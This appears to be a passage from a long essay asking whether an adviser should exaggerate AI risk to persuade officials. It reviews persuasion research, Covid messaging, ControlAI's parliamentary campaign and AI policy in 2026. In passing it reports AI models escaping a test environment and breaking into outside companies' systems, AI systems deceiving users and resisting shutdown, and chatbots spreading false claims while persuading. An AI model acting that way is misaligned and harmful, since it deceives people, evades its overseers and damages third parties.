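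According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six versions harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues. The exception was a post calling for more nuclear power plants. A post calling for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations did no harm, so people seem to have objected to the nuclear policy rather than to a scientist backing any policy. The team's follow-up, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), compared a scientist who only informed people with one who backed an uncontroversial solution and one who backed a controversial solution.

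Party politics may do more damage to credibility. In a later online experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated fictional academics with different political leanings. They found the neutral ones most credible, and the more strongly an academic's posts favoured either side, the less they trusted that academic's research.

These results are mildly encouraging for the adviser who wants to tell the minister that he would refuse the licence. But they come from single posts by strangers, and a minister may expect more neutrality from her own adviser than the public expects from a professor on Facebook. The researchers also tested openness about a policy view, so we can't infer from the results how people would have reacted to a scientist they had caught exaggerating.

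### Chatbots that persuade with false claims

The largest body of evidence on whether persuasion and accuracy conflict concerns chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 AI models tried to change participants' minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers used another AI model to check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

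The models received one of eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Models told to use more facts also got a larger share of them wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Its listeners therefore heard roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of at most about 8 true and 2 false.

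Other changes to the models had mixed effects.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model to imitate past persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Replacing an older GPT-4o with a newer one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
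| Telling Llama 3.1 to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They lean towards the view that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

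This is weaker evidence against lying than it looks. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment compared a model that already made many false claims with one that made slightly more. A skilled liar who invented one decisive fact might do better. Participants were also persuaded despite the falsehoods they heard. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of the claims were false, and the estimated effect on opinion was 15.9 points.

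This is encouraging for human advocates who want to inform people, because it shows that a case with plenty of facts is persuasive. They can avoid the loss of accuracy by checking 25 claims before a meeting and dropping the ones that fail. But a campaign could repeat the chatbots' problem if it kept the lines that moved audiences most and never rechecked them.

The study provides much less evidence about what happens to an adviser who is caught misinforming people. Participants had no history with the chatbot and expected no future dealings with it, and no political opponent was present to correct it. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, around 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, but they had not tested whether people would trust it again after learning that it had misinformed them. The effect may also differ in size for human speakers,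 since a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI is now more persuasive than humans.

### What warnings about AI do to the public

Critics sometimes say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes wrote that people consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This answers the criticism as far as public opinion goes. But survey respondents can worry about several risks at once, whereas a legislature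 has limited time to debate AI and might still be distracted.

An extinction warning can also change how likely people think extinction is. In March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Soares talk about his book at Harvard, where the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

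Most of the audience, 61 per cent, didn't change their answers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. After about an hour, newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

These results don't show whether the audience ended up closer to the truth. In a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without the condition about unimpeded companies, the median AI researcher said 5 per cent. If the researchers were right, most of the people who changed their estimates during the evening moved further from the truth, but if Soares is right, they moved closer to it. The study has other limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge. People chose to attend an event with a frightening title, there was no comparison group,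 some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards, and the speaker helped write up the results. The study is still some evidence that a blunt warning can persuade newcomers without any sign of a backlash in the room.

Persuading people that a danger is real is different from getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Extinction also did poorly in a British trial of 3,467 adults run by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. It scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, while environmental harms scored 100.

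Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with extinction, and these two studies support those who would rather not. Everyone in the American study saw a message, so it can show only that people preferred other messages. A warning could come last and still move people more than no message at all. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly written message can lower a whole theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for mobilising the public, and Social Change Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. These aims don't make the results wrong, but they explain why both teams measured whether a message would mobilise people and not whether it left them better informed.

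More recent tests use more dramatic messages. In July and August 2026 the messaging firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ends with catastrophe. The firm says this worked with both sexes and both ideologies. Focus groups are small, and the firm did not randomly assign people to hear a different story, so this is more a professional's judgement than a measurement. The OpenAI incident is real, which gives campaigners less need to exaggerate than they had a few years ago, but they are still steering their audience if they choose the order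 of the story by how listeners react.

AI may soon tailor stories about risk to each listener. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a system that helps people write about how a distant policy risk could affect their own lives, and reports that it makes such risks feel close. It cites earlier research suggesting that stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes, which is a reason to keep them accurate. It also acknowledges that having people write the story themselves reduces the danger of manipulation but does not remove it.

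### What officials respond to

Ministers may not react as the public does, and there is little research on them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), but a survey of opinions can't show which messages change those opinions.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest described only the think tank. Compared with this last group, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Offices responded equally well whether an email presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue.

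Those percentages are relative. If 10 offices in every 100 had engaged with the basic email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. An office can also show interest in an email without changing its mind. In LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers conclude that facts and arguments are "only part of the case". An adviser could take this as encouragement to tell true stories, but the experiment didn't include false ones, so it gives no reason to think they would do better.

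Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that was closer to actual decisions, though it was not about AI. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, where he met about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random, so he could compare each bill's support among legislators he had briefed on it with its support among the others. The interviewer introduces the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers, and the title indicates that they follow expertise when they get it. If a plain briefing can change a legislator's position, an adviser who exaggerates has to show that the exaggeration adds something.

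### Masks, herd immunity and vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials made statements that served a public purpose but that they later qualified or withdrew. In late February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public from the virus and that a shortage would endanger health workers. In early March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on television that people had no reason to walk around in masks. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings for everyone.

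Fauci later justified the advice by saying that officials had worried hospitals would run out of masks and had not yet known how often people without symptoms spread the virus. The second reason describes an ordinary change of mind in response to evidence. But an official who tells people that masks won't help them because he wants to save masks for nurses is misleading them. Both reasons were probably at work, so it isn't clear how much of the advice was insincere. Officials could have said that masks may help the public, but that nurses needed them more and people should leave them for the hospitals.

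The statements about herd immunity are easier to judge, because Fauci explained them himself. During 2020 he raised his public estimate of the share of people who would need to be immune to stop the virus spreading widely, from 60 or 70 per cent to as much as 85. In December he told the *New York Times* that he had done so partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had given a lower figure when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, and raised it when newer surveys showed that 60 per cent or more would. He also said that nobody knew the true number. He was choosing among plausible figures for their effect, as the minister's adviser does when he reports 40 because it falls within his colleagues' range.

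Polls don't establish that these episodes destroyed trust in public health, although commentators have often said they did. Republicans lost trust in Fauci during 2020, but much of that fall came before the herd immunity interview. President Trump and his allies were also attacking Fauci at the time, so the polls can't separate the effect of the statements from the effect of the attacks. They also don't show whether the statements saved masks for hospitals or persuaded anyone to accept a vaccine.

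*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 people (almost 35 per cent) said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91 per cent of the 265 blamed communication they couldn't understand. About 61 per cent of the 265, or roughly one in five of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms and uncertainties.

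The survey supports openness, but people are poor at identifying the causes of their own opinions, and someone who already distrusted vaccines may have cited official secrecy because it sounded like a respectable reason. The survey also covered only hesitant people, so it can't show how many others felt reassured by a simpler message. More people complained of confusion than of missing information, and a long list of caveats could have made the confusion worse.

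Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks may also have a downside. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, based on interviews with German adults, concludes that the public needs transparent information in order to trust the process, but also that people react sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that those who call for transparency have different aims. Some expect it to increase vaccination, some want to protect trust in science, and others simply think people are entitled to it. An official could achieve the last two aims without increasing vaccination. The adviser should likewise expect that the minister may trust him more after reading an honest briefing and still grant the licence.

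### Peter Gleick and the Heartland Institute

Peter Gleick deceived an opponent rather than the public. In February 2012 he was a respected water scientist and head of the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California. The Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank, campaigned against the mainstream view of climate change. Gleick emailed it under the name of one of its board members and obtained its confidential budget and fundraising plans. On 14 February he sent them anonymously to journalists and campaigners, along with a strategy memo.

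He confessed six days later, when bloggers had already begun to suspect him, partly because of the memo's style. He said the memo had reached him anonymously and he had wanted to check whether it was genuine. He apologised for a serious lapse of judgement and blamed his frustration with organised, secretive attacks on climate science. Heartland called the memo a forgery. Gleick denied writing it, and nobody has established who did.

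Gleick's defenders compared him to a whistleblower or an undercover reporter. The documents were of public interest because they named donors and described a plan to produce teaching materials that questioned climate science. His deception therefore gave the public true information, unlike the 40 from the minister's adviser. But the disputed memo arrived in the same package, which gave Heartland a reason to question all the documents. Attention also shifted to Gleick himself, who had to give up leading a scientific society's task force on ethics.

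Both sides suffered afterwards. Gleick took leave from the Pacific Institute and returned in June, after an investigation it had commissioned. The General Motors Foundation stopped funding Heartland. Other donors left in May, after Heartland put up a billboard linking belief in global warming to the terrorist known as the Unabomber, so its losses weren't all due to Gleick. Many writers predicted that his actions would harm public trust in climate scientists. That fear was reasonable, but the effect of one scandal about a think tank is very hard to detect in national polls, which also respond to the weather and the economy.

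The argument from stakes is usually vague about how long a deception lasts. In this case, a careful, well-respected person with a strong motive for secrecy kept one up for less than a week. However, cases like his come to light because they fail, so the successful ones are missing from the record.

### When exaggeration can work

Exaggeration is most likely to backfire when the speaker makes many predictions, the outcomes soon become known, and the listener keeps track. Weather forecasters work under those conditions, and even there the cry-wolf effect is moderate in the laboratory and disputed outside it. Their warnings can be checked because a forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado arrives. The adviser, however, may need to persuade the minister only once, and a successful exaggeration about AI removes the evidence that could have refuted it. If she believes his 40 and refuses the licence,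 the run never happens, and nobody learns whether it would have gone well.

The listener's knowledge matters too. At Harvard, the newcomers changed their views but the experts did not, and the chatbots' false claims persuaded people who could not check them during the conversation. An adviser could therefore succeed by exaggerating to an inexperienced minister who has no staff, must decide soon and will face the question only once.

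The adviser would, however, be relying on nobody discovering his real estimate. Fauci's reasons came out because he told a reporter, and Gleick's because readers recognised him. The adviser's estimate could come out too, whatever happens to the training run. The experiments give little guidance on how much trust he and other advisers would then lose, because none of them followed listeners who discovered that a trusted expert had inflated a figure.

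They also give him little reason to think he needs the lie. Facts changed opinions more than the other techniques chatbots tried, plain information got legislators' attention almost as well as stories did, and a fictional scientist could usually recommend a policy without losing credibility. An experimenter could test the remaining question by giving one group of officials the honest estimate of 10 per cent, with its range, and another group the inflated 40 per cent. The experimenter would then tell both groups the truth and ask whom they would consult next time.

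## Whether well-informed decision-makers act sensibly

When someone in government hears a warning and does nothing, we should ask why before concluding that honest briefings are useless and that only a lie would work. There are four main possibilities.

1. She doesn't know about the danger.
2. She has heard the figure but doesn't believe it.
3. She believes it but doesn't care enough to pay what acting would cost her.
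4. She believes it and cares, but can't achieve much alone.

Accurate information solves the first problem. It may solve the second if the decision-maker can check the evidence instead of trusting someone else's number. It doesn't solve the third, because the minister who tolerates a 30 per cent risk already has the facts and would need a different view of what is at stake. It doesn't solve the fourth either. The third and fourth are also hard to tell apart, since in both cases people say they are worried and carry on as before.

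Doing nothing can be sensible, too. An adviser who complains that the minister didn't listen may only mean that she disagrees with him.

### Five developers who all believe the figure

Suppose five companies build the most advanced AI systems, and each adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 10. A company that stops alone cuts the total only to 8 and loses its market, so all five company heads can believe the true figure and still keep building.

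Suppose each of them would pay £1 billion to lower the risk by one point, and would lose £5 billion by stopping. If one stops alone, the risk falls by 2 points, which is worth £2 billion to him, so he is £3 billion worse off. If all five stop, the risk falls by 10 points, which is worth £10 billion to each of them, so each is £5 billion better off. But each would do better still if the other four stopped and he didn't, because he would keep his £5 billion and face only 2 points of risk. So promises won't be enough, and the companies need an enforceable agreement.

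| Points of risk each company adds | Total risk | Effect on a company that stops alone | Effect on each company if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | £4.5 billion worse off | £2.5 billion worse off |
| 2 | 10 | £3 billion worse off | £5 billion better off |
| 6 | 30 | £1 billion better off | £25 billion better off |

If the company heads had believed that each company added only half a point, none of them would have wanted an agreement. Learning that the true figure is 2 points doesn't persuade any of them to stop alone, but it gives all five a reason to propose a binding agreement and to support a law that would impose one. Someone who looked only at whether they stopped would wrongly conclude that the information had no effect.

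The example may overstate what a company would achieve by stopping alone, because rivals might hire its staff and serve its customers, so the total might fall only to 9. The example also leaves out a possible benefit of stopping. A company that gave up its market would show legislators that it believed its own warnings, and this might help to bring about the law. Governments that negotiate over AI face the same temptation to free-ride.

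### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best test of the first two reasons, because few parliamentarians had thought about superintelligence when the campaign began. ControlAI asked them to sign a statement that cites experts on the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, after 16 months, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians they met signed, not counting those who already supported the campaign.

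These figures come mostly from ControlAI, and lgonza declares belonging to a group that works with it, but a list of signatories is easy to check. The rate is also impressive. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, roughly 45 a year, while ControlAI was winning more than 90 a year on a much less familiar subject.

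Many of the people ControlAI briefed had not known that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to hear this. Staffers and MPs had also told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some people did.

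It is less clear that the briefings explain all the signatures. García Martínez says that support grew steadily until about 40 or 50 members had signed, then accelerated as members introduced her to colleagues and saw people they trusted taking part. If 48.5 per cent of some 160 meetings produced a signature, they would account for fewer than 80 of the 125, so dozens of members probably signed without a briefing. She also attributes some of the support to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. A member who signs because a respected colleague did may be behaving sensibly, but is relying more on the colleague's judgement than on knowledge of AI.

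ControlAI did not test what a neutral briefing would achieve. It tells legislators that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, a claim that the minister's more optimistic colleagues would reject. Its results show that advocates who are open about their views can win support even with the most frightening language available, but not how many members would have signed after hearing risk estimates ranging from 1 to 50 per cent.

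One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now raises practical steps earlier in the conversation. Parliamentarians later took some of those steps. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 other MPs sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

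The government said the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that without government support, the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November. The government also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, so ignorance doesn't fully explain these decisions, although Britain has recently changed prime minister. Ministers may have disbelieved the warning, or thought that Britain could do little alone. They had also heard much more from the AI industry and its supporters, who had at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, compared with about one for ControlAI.

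Roughly 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons, had signed the statement by May. In the campaign that led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and about 200,000 people wrote to MPs. So ControlAI has shown that information can win supporters, but not yet that it can win enough of them to change what a government does.

### Companies that already knew

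Ignorance of the risk cannot explain how the heads of AI companies behave. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation unless people acted quickly and wisely. A month later Anthropic dropped the central promise of its responsible scaling policy, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

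GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic thought it would fall behind if it slowed down. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the reasoning of the five company heads. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour and did not claim to have found that the danger was smaller.

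Some readers doubt that the old promise ever meant Anthropic would stop alone. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, one participant accepts that such commitments were partly meant to lead to government policy, but thinks it would be odd for "if needed, we will delay" to have included an unstated exception for when others were not delaying. Outsiders who relied on the plain wording have reason to feel misled, even if Anthropic's new position is more realistic.

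The collective action argument is also convenient for a company that cares more about its market than about the risk. Anthropic's rivals have made similar arguments. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A company head could say this sincerely, or because he was confident that the others would not do so. We could find out by proposing a rule that binds everyone and seeing whether he supports it.

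In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* recounts that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and that Anthropic found its models had compromised three organisations. In this case, information from a rival clearly changed what a company did. But a company has selfish reasons to repair a faulty test environment, and even if it suspends some work for a few weeks to do so, it loses far less than it would by giving up its market. A short pause for repairs is therefore weak evidence of whether it would stop for the sake of everyone else.

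By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for the industry to "pace" AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had also joined calls for a possible slowdown. Around the same time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the developers of superintelligence think it might kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent.

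Coxon and Hubinger told outsiders what some insiders already believed, which was news to the outsiders and put pressure on the companies. The incidents also both informed people and added pressure, because a break-in is a scandal as well as evidence that a sceptic can't dismiss as a forecast. Information and pressure are therefore hard to separate as causes of the calls for pacing. But Amodei had written about the danger in January without asking for the frontier to be paced in this way, so the events in between probably mattered more than any change in his basic view of the risk.

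Going by the five-developer example, we would expect a company head who believes the figure and won't stop alone to call for everyone to slow down. The same call would suit one who wanted to look responsible but wouldn't have to slow down because his rivals refused. A slowdown would give researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to negotiate, though neither would be certain to succeed. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* therefore goes too far in dismissing pacing altogether, arguing that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the threat.

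### What the White House acted on

President Trump's administration opposes binding rules on AI. It has an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yet in June 2026 it asked OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model while officials reviewed the cybersecurity risks. OpenAI agreed, and hours later Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

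Of the government decisions of 2026, this one best supports the view that well-informed decision-makers act sensibly. Officials who disliked regulation intervened when they learned what the models could do to computer systems, and they did so before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Self-interest probably contributed, because a government that decides who may use a powerful hacking tool gains power over its rivals and over the companies. That is uncomfortably close to the feared outcome in which a government that understands AI correctly uses that understanding to secure its own superiority.

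Trump has responded differently to misalignment risk. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, he doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control, and he maintains that nobody can hold back its development. He gives both the second and the fourth reasons for inaction, and it is hard to say which matters more. If only the fourth mattered, we would expect him to seek a binding agreement with China. He and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, which is a start, but agreeing on that doesn't require either leader to give anything up.

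In late September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in AI. Trump had not come to share the fears about misalignment, so the summer's incidents and the approaching midterm elections explain the accord better than new beliefs do.

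On 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may discover things that boards and officials don't know, which would help with the first reason for inaction. But the accord is voluntary and any company can leave it, so it doesn't solve the problem of the five developers.

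Meanwhile, Americans were getting less information from their government. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the small federal centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed a framework for testing models that month but did not publish it. Legislators can't act on test results that officials withhold, so some of Congress's apparent indifference may be ignorance, which the executive could easily reduce by sharing the results.

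### Congress and the states after the election

In November the Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the poll doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters who feared extinction. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. He also reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

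More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new AI safety caucus. In early December, Congress had three serious bills before it that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.

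This bill would turn the five-developer example into a real test. A company head who said he could not slow down alone should support it, or propose something better that also binds his rivals. If he lobbies against every version, we can reasonably suspect that he never cared enough about the risk.

Legislators may still fail to pass the bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Even legislators who know about the risk, believe it is real and care about it could act too late.

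States can act sooner, but their actions so far are weak evidence of how information affects decisions. California's SB 53 came before the incidents of 2026, and the governor may have signed it simply because it required less than the bill he had vetoed. Democrats have now won full control of six more state governments, but their candidates often promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, and it isn't clear how many will turn to misalignment. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

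### Two readings of the same year

An optimist would point out that ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and that by autumn 2026 there were bills against superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. Hashim and his colleagues think politicians' vague statements have become "concrete bill text that actually tackles the risks". On this reading, concern grows with the evidence. Decision-makers are slow but reachable, and an adviser can best help by making sure they understand the next incident when it happens. That fits Ngo's advice to worry less about whether officials are alarmed and more about whether they are competent.

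A pessimist will reply that the best-informed people did the least about the risk. Company heads warned of catastrophe and kept building AI. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause while its head was publishing warnings. The British government heard the case for a ban and declined to adopt one, and the American government stopped publishing its tests as the public grew more anxious. It took escaped AI agents to prompt three bills, none of which has passed, so getting a law may take a much worse incident.

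Both readings are accurate, but about different people. Backbench legislators had much to learn and little to lose by speaking up, and many of them responded when somebody explained the danger. Company heads already knew about the danger and had a great deal to lose, and most went only as far as asking for rules that would apply to everybody. The pessimist is right that more information won't make company heads stop alone, but this doesn't show that informing has failed, because legislators have been learning and can bind all the companies at once. Her best evidence is about timing, since a process that takes five years will be too late if dangerous systems arrive within two or three.

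### What failure to act would justify

If the pessimist is right that well-informed decision-makers don't act sensibly, an adviser might feel that honesty has been tried and has failed. Whether a lie could do better depends on what is holding them back.

Decision-makers who don't know the risk need to hear the truth, and those who don't believe a risk estimate of 10 per cent have no obvious reason to believe one of 40 per cent. Many people already suspect that warnings about AI are a sales technique. When the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister about superintelligence in September, he argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. He evidently expected some readers to think they weren't, and an adviser caught inflating risk figures would give those readers proof of their suspicion.

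Lying to people who can't act alone is mostly useless. With the illustrative numbers above, a company head would stop alone only if he thought each company added more than 5 points of risk, which is two and a half times the true figure, and his own researchers could tell him that was wrong. Exaggerating the risk could make a binding agreement look more valuable, but the true figure already makes one worth having. Governments would also want to examine the evidence before restraining their own companies, and would keep examining it for as long as the agreement lasted.

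The remaining decision-makers know about the risk and believe it is real but don't care enough to act, and a lie might move them. Someone who thinks that 11 more senators could prevent extinction will be strongly tempted to frighten them with a false number. But senators care about other things, such as keeping their seats, and voters can openly use that to put pressure on them. If four in five Americans want safety rules to stay, campaigners can tell a senator so, tell his constituents how he voted, and support his opponent. A senator who gives in changes his vote for a reason that he and everyone else can see, even if he never comes to care about misalignment.

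People who don't run campaigns can apply pressure in other ways. Employees can resign and explain why, as Coxon did, or take evidence of danger to a regulator. People harmed by an AI system can sue. Protesters can march, and some may break a minor law in public and accept the penalty, so that the authorities can still judge them and the public can still disagree. Legislators without enough votes to override a veto can start with measures that both parties like. Wiblin suggests protecting whistleblowers, requiring incidents to be reported to Congress, and attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

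All of this could fail too, and an adviser who had told the truth would then have to live with that choice. But in 2026 many of the people who kept building these systems already estimated the risk to be frighteningly high, and a higher estimate from the adviser would not have given them a way to stop together.
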